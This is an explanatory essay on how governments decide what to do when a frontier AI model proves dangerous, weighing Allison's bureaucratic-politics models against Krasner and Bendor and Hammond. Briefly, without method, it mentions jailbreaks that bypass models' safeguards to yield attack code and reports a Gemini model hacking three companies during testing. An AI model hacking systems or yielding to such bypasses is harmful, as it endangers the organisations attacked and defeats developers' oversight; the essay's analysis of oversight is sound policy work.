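# How personal relationships, agency rivalry and routine procedures shape government decisions about frontier AI

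## What governments must decide when a model proves dangerous, and who decides

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of them can find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them, so developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that catch some of what gets through. Suppose a company's testers report a hole in these safeguards in a model that went on sale last week. Anyone who words a request in a certain way gets the attack code. The model already has many users, some of them abroad, and the trick will probably leak. The government has a few days to decide whether to order the model offline, restrict who may use it, press the developer for a repair, warn the banks and hospitals that attackers would try first, or wait.

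A government's response to a dangerous model may depend on matters that have little to do with the model, such as which official hears first, which agency regards the problem as its own, and which procedures already exist. Theories that explain government action this way are called bureaucratic politics, and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote the best-known version. The facts of the case and the wishes of the president or prime minister may explain the response about as well, and more simply. Changing who gets told and which office decides can improve the response if the bureaucratic account is right, but will make little difference if the simpler one is.

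In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two AI models made by Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, cites press reports that another US company had already told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards.

### What counts as a finding, and where findings come from

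A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can do serious harm, or that users can bypass the safeguards against such harm. The two problems need different remedies. A developer can often fix a bypass while the model stays in service, but a capability is part of the model itself. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it), it cannot repair the copies other people hold. Unlike an incident, a finding can come before anyone has been harmed, which leaves officials a lot of room to disagree.

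The developer is often the first to know that a model is dangerous, because it tests the model before anyone else has it. Google disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites this episode in arguing for a slowdown. But developers have a commercial reason to play down what they find.

Government testers are another source. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research organisation, reported this spring that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from eight. The British government used that figure in April when it wrote to business leaders about AI-driven cyber attacks, in an announcement WiredGov reprinted as *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

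Rivals and customers also find problems with models, and their motives are harder to judge. Amazon, whose chief executive reportedly telephoned the White House before the June controls, supplies Anthropic with cloud services, invests in it and makes competing models. A warning from such a company may still be true, but the official who takes the call needs someone else to look at the evidence.

Intelligence agencies also want to be a source. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. Its findings may be classified, which would make them hard for the developer to contest. Outside researchers can publish what they like, but they usually see only the public version of a model and may not know anyone in government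 to contact.

### Who can act

No US statute gives one agency the job of stopping a dangerous model. The nearest thing to a general plan is an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them, and it states that it does not create mandatory licensing. To compel developers, the government therefore has to use older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, chiefly the laws on export control and military procurement.

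The table lists the main actors. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the Commerce unit that tests frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. ONCD is the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The last column is a generalisation from each body's mission, and individual officials will depart from it.

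| Actor | Legal powers | Expertise | Usual concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Can require a licence before controlled technology goes to foreigners, even inside the United States | Export risk; model testing through CAISSI | Diversion to foreign militaries; the business of US firms |
| Defense (now styled the Department of War) | Awards and ends contracts; can label a company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from specified defence work | Military use of AI | That no supplier can switch off or alter AI the forces rely on |
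| NSA (part of Defense) | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; cannot block a release | Cyber attack and defence; classified tests | Early access to models; foreign threats |
| ONCD | Advises and coordinates | Cyber policy | Security of government and critical networks |
| Treasury | Runs a clearinghouse for software flaws; imposes financial sanctions | Banks and payments | Attacks on the financial system |
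| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies; leads the federal AI task force | Foreign intelligence | What other states can do or steal |
| White House staff | None over companies; draft orders and control what reaches the president | Politics; science policy | The president's agenda |
| President | Can direct all of the above, within the law | Relies on advisers | Whatever the president puts first |

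The expertise to assess a model and the authority to restrict it belong to different government bodies. The NSA can assess a model but cannot restrict it. Commerce can restrict exports, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that does so, told Congress at a July hearing that the bureau leaves the technical assessment to CAISSI (S&P Global, 2026). CAISSI is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

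Each power also has limits. Commerce told industry in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown. Nearly everyone uses frontier models remotely. Defense's leverage comes from purchasing. *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, complains that contract negotiations, rather than a legislature, were settling how the military may use AI. The table's concern for Defense comes from a presidential memorandum, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that requires companies to get approval before they disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on. An official with that concern and one worried about leaks to China can want different responses to the same finding.

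Responsibility for overseeing frontier AI keeps changing. In a law firm alert, Austin and Barsky (2026) interpreted the June order as giving the NSA and Treasury central oversight roles. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that answers to the president and the chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The vice president and the Treasury secretary also have seats on it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check who decides what because, as of September, the White House had not published the testing framework it had finished a month earlier (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

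Britain's expertise is better organised, but it has less power to use it. AISI tests models on roughly eight times CAISSI's budget, and the National Cyber Security Centre is the technical authority on cyber threats. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, monitor the risk to banks. AISI can also go straight to the prime minister, as it did in a letter to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). But British rules mostly apply to AI at the point of use, a minister told the Commons in an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps. Ministers have started on statutory access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers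 over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause, tabled in October, that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

### Six tests of a sound response

A sound response meets six tests, and the standard throughout is what officials could have known at the time.

1. The finding reaches someone with authority while action can still help. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that a scenario is enough to work out in advance who would detect the problem, which agency would own it, whom to consult and what legal powers it would take. A report that spends four days in a general inbox fails here, however good the later decision.

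2. Someone independent checks the finding and compares the model with others. If three rival models write the same attack code on request, withdrawing one of them protects hardly anybody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds the June order weak on this point, since the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and rules on which models cross it. It proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres.

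3. Officials consider more than one option. Between doing nothing and a shutdown there is a deadline for repair, a release limited to trusted partners, or a quiet warning to the likeliest targets. A memo with one workable choice in it fails even if that choice happens to be the best.

4. The measure fits the risk and the law. An order meant to keep a model from foreign spies should not also cut off the hospital that uses it to find holes in its own network. And it needs a statute that covers it, or a court may undo it at the worst moment.

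5. Agencies and companies carry out the measure as the decision makers intended. The June controls named only foreigners, but Anthropic said it could not separate them from other users at short notice and switched the models off for everyone.

6. Officials review the measure and can reverse it. This is easier when they have written down a reason, because otherwise nobody can say when the reason has lapsed. Commerce's June letter gave none, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), though the department did withdraw the controls within weeks after a fresh evaluation.

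A government that must act within three days cannot first check the finding with a month of tests. Governments usually take a narrow measure at once, then widen or drop it when the results come in. This works only if the measure is easy to reverse. A personal call to a cabinet secretary gets the finding to someone with authority within the hour, but it also lets the caller choose which evidence the secretary sees first.

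None of the tests depends on whether harm followed. Suppose that one bypass in ten leads to a serious attack. A government that ignores every report will look right nine times out of ten, and it has a 59 per cent chance of ignoring five in a row without an attack. A careful decision can also look wrong. Officials may check a finding thoroughly and restrict the model, then see an attack come through a different model that nobody had flagged. A restriction that works is the hardest decision to judge, because the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the restriction prevented one.

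British pandemic planning shows how to judge planners fairly after a bad outcome. Influenza topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations failed to anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Failing to predict that virus is weak evidence of bad planning. The planners can more fairly be criticized for preparing for so narrow a range of pandemics, because they could have seen that weakness beforehand, and an official review did recommend planning for a wider range of scenarios.

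### Relationships, turf and procedures

Accounts of government decisions tend to conflate three causes. A personal relationship gives someone more access or credibility than their office alone would, and it is lost when that person leaves. Turf is the tasks, authority and budget that an agency regards as its own, and it outlasts any one official. A standard operating procedure is an agency's preset routine for handling a class of cases, and it can shape a decision even when nobody involved has a friend to help or a budget to defend.

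The fate of the June order's first draft is an example of personal relationships, or at least access, shaping a decision. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that in late May 2026 the White House abruptly postponed the signing after it had already invited AI executives. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the reversal to "a few last-minute calls". (Lawfare, which published the piece, lists Rozenshtein as a member of Anthropic's staff, and the company has an interest in the subject.) The signed version cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30. It is unclear from this episode whether the callers succeeded because of who they were to the president or because they spoke for an industry that any president would hear out. To show that the relationship made the difference, one would need a case in which a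 stranger raised a similar objection and failed.

Agency rivalry may also have shaped the same text. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft left the commerce secretary out of the chain of consultation, while the signed order included the secretary. Commerce already housed the government's model testers, so the department may have wanted the role to protect its work, or a careful drafter may have noticed the omission. The order's wording fits either explanation. Evidence of rivalry is stronger when the rivalry harms the agencies involved. For example, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that a White House official blamed "coordination problems" with Commerce for a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials.

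The clearest example of procedure shaping a decision is the "is-informed" letter, by which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. When a company applies for a licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler told Congress that the letter needs no formal sign-off from any of them. An official who uses the letter therefore gets a faster decision that fewer people have examined, whatever the official's motives. Sometimes the motive is to avoid the other departments, and the official is then using the procedure to compete with them for authority.

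A single event can involve personal relationships, agency rivalry and routine procedures and still have an ordinary explanation. Kessler would not confirm or deny the reported call from Amazon's chief executive, but said that the June letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on Commerce's own evaluation of the risk. Kessler was defending the department, but the answer could be true even if a call preceded the letter. The call may have affected when Commerce looked at the model, and the evaluation may have determined what Commerce did next.

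## Bureaucratic politics theory and its critics

Scholars have argued about bureaucratic politics largely through one case, the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy called together a group of advisers, the ExCom, who debated in secret for most of a week. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later withdrew the missiles. Kennedy gave the crisis almost all his time, so agencies and their routines ought to have had less influence than usual. If they shaped the outcome even here, they probably shape many other decisions.

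Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) explained the US blockade of Cuba using three different models of what a government is. The article was a shorter version of a 1968 conference paper with the same title, and Allison expanded the argument into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. The second edition (Allison and Zelikow, 1999) kept the three models and replaced most of the text. Allison compared explaining a government's actions to watching chess on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. Most viewers would assume a single player with a plan. After several games, a viewer might suspect that separate teams each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move.

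Allison described his three accounts as a way of producing hypotheses, not testing them. He also had limited evidence. Morgan (2023) points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of how historians' views have changed, that people close to Kennedy wrote most of the early accounts. Once historians had the Soviet files and Kennedy's secret tapes of the meetings, Allison and Zelikow conceded that some explanations in the first edition were wrong. The details below come mostly from the 1968 paper and are meant to show how the models work, not to serve as settled history.

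### The rational actor model

Allison's Model I treats the government as one person with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option leads. This person picks the option with the best consequences. Allison thought that nearly all scholars, officials and newspaper readers think about governments this way, mostly without noticing. They see what a nation did and work back to a goal that would make the action sensible. The model also predicts that a government becomes less likely to choose an option as that option becomes more expensive or less likely to work. Nuclear deterrence relies on the other side behaving like this.

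Model I explains the blockade by comparing it with the five other responses to the missiles that the ExCom considered. Doing nothing would have let Khrushchev get away with a deception. Diplomacy was slow, the Soviet Union could veto anything the United Nations proposed, and the missiles would become ready to fire while the diplomats talked. A secret offer to Fidel Castro was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have sent Americans into battle against 20,000 Soviet troops. An air strike might miss some missiles and would kill Russians. The blockade did nothing about the missiles already on the island, but it left the next move to Khrushchev, put any fighting in waters where the US Navy was far stronger, and kept the harsher options in reserve.

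Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that Allison made his rational actor too simple for a fair comparison with the other two models. The actor seems to pursue one goal at a time, although the Soviet Union could have wanted to improve its nuclear position, protect Cuba and embarrass Washington simultaneously. The actor also decides only once, is always certain of the facts, and gives little thought to its adversary's reasoning.

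Bendor and Hammond illustrate the last point with a small game. The United States chooses between a hard search of Cuba and a casual one, while the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. The Soviets want to install only if the search is casual, and the Americans want to search hard only if the Soviets install. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable. For the Americans, the outcomes are worth 1 if they catch the missiles, −1 if they miss them, −1 if they search hard for nothing, and 2 if they search casually when there is nothing to find. If the Soviets install with probability *q*, a hard search is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) on average and a casual one −*q* + 2(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 3/5, so the Americans then have no reason to prefer either.

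Inconsistent behaviour on its own is weak evidence for bureaucratic politics. If the Americans search hard one month and casually the next, the cause might be a quarrel between agencies, but two perfectly unified governments could produce the same record.

Model I has another weakness that better mathematics won't fix. An analyst who picks the goal after seeing the action can make almost any action look rational. If Kennedy had bombed the missile sites, the analyst would have said his goal was to destroy them before they were ready. The model can fail a test only if someone writes down the goals and options beforehand. Allison and Zelikow answered part of the criticism by adding game theory and psychology to the 1999 version. But Bendor and Hammond's criticism of the original still holds. Allison tested such a weak version of rational choice that he never showed it explains the crisis worse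 than his alternatives do.

### The organizational process model

In Model II the government is a loose alliance of large organisations, and most of what looks like a decision is their routine output. Hundreds of people can act together only if they have rehearsed, so each agency keeps a small stock of prepared actions built from standard operating procedures. Leaders can choose among these actions and combine them, but they can seldom get a new one quickly. Allison writes that in 1914 the Russian tsar could order only full mobilisation or none, because his army had no procedure for a partial one.

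Model II's main prediction is that an agency will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Its staff prepare for a few standard scenarios and treat an unusual case as one of them. They keep programmes going after the costs exceed the benefits. They resist any new task that conflicts with their existing goals and change abruptly only after an undeniable failure.

Allison took his best illustration from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a formal war warning, a report that Japanese embassies were destroying their code machines, and several other signals. A single rational actor would have moved the fleet out of harbour and sent up air patrols. The Navy instead followed the same routine as the day before until the attack began.

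Routine also determined when Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba. An American agent saw the back end of one on 12 September. Such reports took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived on the 21st, two days after the heads of intelligence had approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The committee that approved U-2 flights had steered them away from the west of the island for fear of losing a plane to the new anti-aircraft missiles there. On 4 October it agreed to look at the west. The successful flight came ten days later, after the CIA and the Air Force had argued about whose pilots should fly it.

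Kennedy's options had a similar history. He first preferred a quick strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force already had plans for attacking Cuba and offered a version that called for as many as 500 sorties. It would not promise that a smaller attack would destroy every missile, because its analysts had classed the missiles as "mobile". During the second week, civilian experts worked out that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days.

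The Navy had a detailed plan for a blockade and disliked interference with it. When the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the chief of naval operations waved the Navy's manual at him and shouted, "It's all in there." Allison also inferred from ships' positions that the Navy had never followed Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba. He called that part of his account somewhat speculative.

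In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner re-examined the same episodes and saw the president's wishes in most of them. The committee that restricted the U-2 flights feared losing the country's best source of intelligence, which is a national concern, and it consulted Kennedy before lifting the restriction. Krasner attributes only five of the ten days' delay to the agencies' quarrel, and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. The 1968 paper makes this division less certain. It reports a guess by intelligence officials that the engine failed on an Air Force plane with an Air Force pilot, and that the two agencies then resumed their argument.

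Krasner is less convincing about the air strike. He thinks Kennedy would probably have preferred the blockade even if the Air Force had been more optimistic. McNamara and the president's brother Robert had other objections to a strike, and Kennedy had learned to distrust military estimates from the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. But on 21 October, with the blockade all but decided, Kennedy asked the Air Force's experts again whether a precise strike was possible, which suggests the answer still mattered to him.

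Krasner's more general objection is that routines cannot explain sharp changes of policy. Under Model II, an agency behaves today much as it did yesterday, so the model cannot account for President Nixon's visit to China or his new economic policy. Allison allows for abrupt change after a disaster, but Nixon's visit did not follow one. Model II seems best at explaining quiet periods and the way agencies carry out orders. Explaining a sudden shift, such as the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to control models that people use remotely, requires asking who wanted the change.

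### Simple rules, complicated results

Bendor and Hammond accept Model II's claim that agencies follow simple rules, but deny that this makes agencies predictable. One of their examples is tit for tat, the rule of cooperating at first and then doing whatever the other party did last time. A regulator could treat AI developers this way, trusting any company that reported its last problem promptly and restricting any company that hid one. It would then treat similar findings in opposite ways, depending on the company's record. An outsider would see favouritism or muddle, though the regulator's staff had followed one short rule throughout.

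A fixed rule can produce erratic behaviour when each decision depends on the one before. Bendor and Hammond give the example of a rule that sets the decision after *x* at 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, the decisions run 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, and they never settle down, though the rule involves no chance. No agency works like this, but the example shows that Allison's inference from fixed rules to steady behaviour needs an extra assumption about the kind of rules.

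Learning from experience can also keep an agency from settling on one remedy. In Bendor and Hammond's model, an official has two remedies, which work with probabilities *p* and *q*, and leans a little more each time towards whichever has just succeeded. The official ends up using the first remedy (1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)] of the time. With success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, that is two thirds, so the official keeps using the worse remedy a third of the time. Someone who knew the success rates would always use the better one.

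Bendor and Hammond also think Allison underrated what organisations can do. A person can attend to one thing at a time, while an agency can give each part of a problem to a different specialist. It can also set several teams to work on the same part, as the US Navy did when it developed the Polaris missile. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under those conditions, if three teams each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a hole in a model's safeguards, the chance that at least one finds it is 94 per cent. The chance is lower if the teams run the same test prompts, because they will tend to miss the same hole.

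Allison took Model II's central ideas from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, who thought much better of routines. Simon assumed that people can keep only a little in mind at once, and he valued routines because they free people to think about whatever is new in a situation. Because Allison started from a perfectly rational actor, every routine looked like a defect. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have found the missiles or run the blockade without routines. In the 1999 edition, Allison and Zelikow largely concede this point, describing organisations as first enlarging and then constraining what a government can do. When a frontier AI model is found to have a dangerous capability, a government with no procedure for responding may do worse than one with a clumsy procedure.

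### The governmental politics model

Model III drops the assumption that top officials agree with each other. Each is a player with a job to protect, a view of the national interest, friends, obligations and a reputation. A player's power comes from formal authority, expertise and outside support, from skill in using them, and from whether other players believe in that skill. Players bargain through action channels, the established procedures that determine who takes part in a given kind of decision and when. Their competing efforts often produce an outcome that none of them wanted at the start.

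Much of this bargaining concerns the interests of agencies. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official who belonged to the same Harvard study group as Allison, gave the classic account. Officials want their agency to keep the mission they regard as its real work, and they judge proposals by their effect on that mission. They want a secure budget, but will sometimes accept less money to keep their autonomy, meaning control over their own people and operations. They also protect morale, because staff who see no future in the agency leave. Krasner's summary of the theory gives a similar list of budget, autonomy, morale and the scope of an agency's activities.

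Allison's paper gives an example of how these interests work. Kennedy's first defence budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more money, yet the Air Force protested loudly, which baffled civilian officials. Air Force leaders objected because the budget had also cut their share of total defence spending, and they cared about their standing against the Army and the Navy.

In Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis, each adviser saw a different problem. McNamara said at first that "a missile is a missile" and that the ones in Cuba made little difference to the military balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, feared that his brother would become an American Tojo, a reference to Japan's prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. The president had warned in September that he would act against offensive missiles in Cuba,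 and congressional elections were weeks away.

On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy leaned towards an air strike. On the second he flew to Connecticut to campaign, and by the time he came back McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen had united behind a blockade. The Joint Chiefs, the director of the CIA and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wanted the strike. Allison thought the president was swayed more by who supported each option than by how well they argued. This is the theory's boldest claim about personal relationships, but it is hard to check because the people Kennedy trusted may also have had the better case.

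Kennedy's words fit more than one model. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the historian Barton Bernstein quotes him telling the ExCom on 16 October, "Last month I should have said we don't care." This sounds like Model III, with a president trapped by what he had said in an election season. But Kennedy went on to argue that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks, as a rational actor who cared about credibility would also have thought.

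#### Where officials sit and where they stand

The theory's best-known proposition, "where you stand depends on where you sit," means that an official's position on an issue follows from the official's job. Krasner tested it on the ExCom and found that it often failed. The generals did want to use force, but McNamara, who ran the military, was among the most cautious members. Acheson had no agency to defend, and Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to a department. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the defense secretary argued for diplomacy and the secretary of state spoke up for the military.

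Allison's proposition was narrower than the slogan, claiming high reliability for "large classes of issues" such as budgets and weapons purchases. His example was a quarrel over the B-36 bomber, in which an admiral told Congress that the plane was a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary praised it. A nuclear crisis falls outside that range, so McNamara's caution over Cuba is weak evidence against the narrower claim.

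One of Krasner's examples does fall inside it, however. In the dispute over Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers, McNamara sided against the Air Force and with the president, who was worried about the budget. A defender of the proposition could reply that holding down costs is part of a defense secretary's job, but if the job includes whatever the official turned out to want, no official's behavior can count against the proposition.

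Allison made the theory harder to test by adding that officials bring "baggage" to their jobs, including past commitments and personal debts. That is surely true, but it lets an analyst explain away any failed prediction. Bendor and Hammond call Model III an "analytical kitchen sink" because Allison included everything that could matter and never said how the parts fit together. The claim that officials' positions follow their agency's interests can be tested if someone writes down each agency's interest before learning what its officials said. Later researchers have tried this with archives and experiments.

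#### Who chooses the players

Krasner's most basic objection is that Allison sometimes treats the president as one powerful player among several, even though the president appoints most of the others, can dismiss them, influences their budgets and decides who gets a hearing. Robert Kennedy had a leading role in the Cuban missile crisis because his brother wanted him there, though as attorney general he had no official claim to one. President Kennedy also vetoed the ExCom's decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site after the Soviets shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October. If a president chooses advisers for their views, their influence is mostly an indirect form of the president's own.

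Krasner's argument is strong for the people closest to a president but weaker further down the hierarchy. Presidents don't choose a commerce secretary for their views on how to treat a jailbroken model, since the problem may not exist when the appointment is made. Krasner also shows that a president can design the channels, but not that the president designed a particular channel to produce a particular result. Many channels are left over from an earlier administration.

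Advisers may also agree more than Model III suggests, and bargaining explains very little when they all see the world the same way. Bendor and Hammond cite the political scientist Robert Art, who pointed out in 1973 that senior officials were unanimous about using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic once they thought nothing less would work.

Bendor and Hammond distinguish officials who have different goals from those who share a goal but disagree about what will achieve it, a distinction that Allison blurred. The first group has to bargain, while members of the second can try to persuade each other. Much of the ExCom's debate looks like the second kind of disagreement. Model III also implies that nobody intended the outcome, yet by the end of the week the president and his closest aides preferred the blockade.

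If an intelligence official calls a bypass of an AI model's safeguards serious and a Commerce official calls it minor, each may be protecting an agency, or they may have read the same test results differently. New evidence helps to distinguish these explanations, because an official who changes position after seeing results from a better test was probably arguing about the facts.

#### The charge that the theory excuses leaders

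Krasner thought the theory was dangerous as well as mistaken, because voters can hold a president responsible only if the president controls what the government does. If Vietnam was a war that, in the words of Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, "no president … desired or intended", then nobody is to blame for it and elections cannot correct it. Krasner suspected that this conclusion appeals to leaders because they would rather seem ineffective than immoral.

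This is a good reason to distrust officials who blame the bureaucracy, but the theory can be true even when it is convenient for them. It also excuses leaders less than Krasner feared. A president may be unable to stop two agencies from quarrelling over a spy plane on a given afternoon, but can decide beforehand which of them will fly it. Anyone who knows that an action channel is broken and doesn't try to fix it has chosen to leave it that way.

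### Where Models II and III overlap

Bendor and Hammond tried to classify the three models by how many decision makers there are, whether they share goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Model I clearly has one rational decision maker who knows everything relevant. Models II and III can both fall into the same category, with many decision makers who have conflicting goals, limited powers of reasoning and incomplete information. Allison meant Models II and III to be different theories, but he never specified the difference.

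Allison's own evidence shows that his organisational and bargaining models overlap. His 1968 paper explains the delayed U-2 flight first as the product of organisations defending their territory, and later as the product of bargaining among members of a committee. It treats the Air Force's mistaken estimate both as the output of a planning routine and as something the advocates of a blockade used to make their case. In 1972 Allison and Halperin merged the two models into one. Bendor and Hammond think this was a step backwards, because it combined the theories before anyone had worked out what each of them claimed. The 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision* separated the models again and revised both. In a review of that edition, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000), Bernstein judged that it did not explain the crisis and left some of the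 first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

Delays caused by routine and by rivalry can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. If a warning about a model arrives late because reports of that type take ten days to process, the remedy is a faster procedure. If it arrives late because two agencies were fighting over who would deliver it, a faster procedure won't help, and somebody has to decide which agency is responsible. An observer can distinguish the two by checking whether similar reports usually take ten days even when nobody gains by holding them up.

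### One finding under four explanations

Suppose a university team reports that a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water plants. The model has been on sale for two weeks, and two rival models do almost as well. The developer says a repair will take ten days. The president has said repeatedly that American AI companies should face as few restrictions as possible. Commerce, the NSA and the White House staff hear about the report within a day.

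The table gives the three models' predictions and adds Krasner's alternative, in which the president's wishes decide the matter.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Officials compare all three models and treat equal risks alike. The measure depends on the danger and the cost, for instance a deadline for the repair and a warning to water plants | Officials restrict one model and ignore two that are equally dangerous, or the measure changes when the evidence and the costs have not |
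| President's wishes | The measure is light, whatever the agencies advise, and the agencies soon fall into line | A harsh measure that the president opposed goes ahead and stays in force |
| Organizational process | Each agency uses the nearest tool it already has: Commerce a licence requirement, the NSA a classified study. Water plants get a warning only if some office already has the job of warning them | Agencies quickly design and carry out a new measure that suits this case |
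| Governmental politics | Officials' advice follows their agencies' interests. The result is a compromise that nobody proposed, and it changes with who is in the room. A report from a trusted friend gets further than the same report from a stranger | Officials argue against their own agencies' interests, or the result stays the same when the participants change |

Most single observations will fit several rows. Commerce might impose a licence requirement because a careful official concluded that foreign attackers were the main danger, because licensing is its usual tool, or because its secretary wanted the department in charge. Comparisons are more informative, and the best would involve two similar findings that reached the government by different routes, or one finding that officials reconsidered after an important participant had left.

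The explanation in each row can also escape refutation in its own way. A rational actor's goals, an agency's interests and a president's wishes all have to be on record before the finding. Otherwise, an analyst can claim that a silent president wanted whatever happened. Erratic behaviour does not refute the organizational process model unless the analyst knows the rule the organization was following.

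Evidence about bargaining is also the hardest to get. Allison warned that documents tend to leave it out, each participant knows only a small part of the story, and memories soon change. An official record that doesn't mention bargaining is therefore weak evidence that none took place. An anonymous official's account of a turf fight is also weak evidence, because the official was probably on one side of it.

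### When even the critics expect bureaucratic politics

Krasner did think agencies could decide policy when the president was paying no attention, because some options would then never reach the president and others would get only a glance. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl that supports this. Kohl compared several models of how presidents work with their subordinates and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and top aides neglected an issue or had no clear view of what they wanted. So a president who cares a great deal about AI but has never decided how to weigh security against growth may still leave the agencies plenty of room.

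Krasner also made an exception for crises, in which the president may have to use the options agencies have ready because there is no time to improve them. His example is the Air Force's plan for Cuba, which civilian experts corrected too late to affect the first decision.

Krasner's largest concession is that Allison was more convincing about how governments carry out policy than about how they choose it. During the blockade, Kennedy was following the details for most of every day, yet the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before he and his advisers knew that American ships had made contact with any Soviet vessels.

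Bendor and Hammond add two conditions under which a president may have to yield to subordinates. First, an official may have powerful friends outside the executive branch, above all in Congress, who can retaliate against the president for a decision. This matters less when the president's advisers are divided, because, as Art noted, the president can then side with whichever group he or she prefers. Second, the official may know something the president doesn't. An agency that tests an AI model can influence which problems the president hears about, what the advice says and how well anyone checks the results afterwards. The president can reduce this advantage by consulting more widely and studying the problem, but only after realising that some information is missing.

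A new finding about a frontier model will often meet several of these conditions at once. It is technical and urgent, and the president may not hear of it for the first day or two. By the time the president takes an interest, officials will already have decided which tests to run and whom to tell.

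## What archives and experiments with officials show

To test whether officials' policy positions follow from their jobs, researchers need to make a prediction before they read the archives. For foreign crises, the obvious prediction is that the State Department, which conducts diplomacy, will favour peaceful measures and the Defense Department will favour force.

A political scientist checked this against 61 crises, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, in which the president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. The evidence came mainly from memos to the president and records of meetings he attended, which contain 5,404 statements by 176 people. For each crisis, the researcher compared the civilians at Defense with their counterparts at State. Defense was more aggressive in 30 per cent of cases and State in 25 per cent. In the rest, the two departments wanted much the same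 thing.

That works out at about 18 crises against 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. But 33 disagreements are too few to show that an official's department makes no difference. The figures are consistent with Defense being the more aggressive side in 38 to 70 per cent of disagreements. That range rules out Defense nearly always being more aggressive, but not a moderate tendency in either direction.

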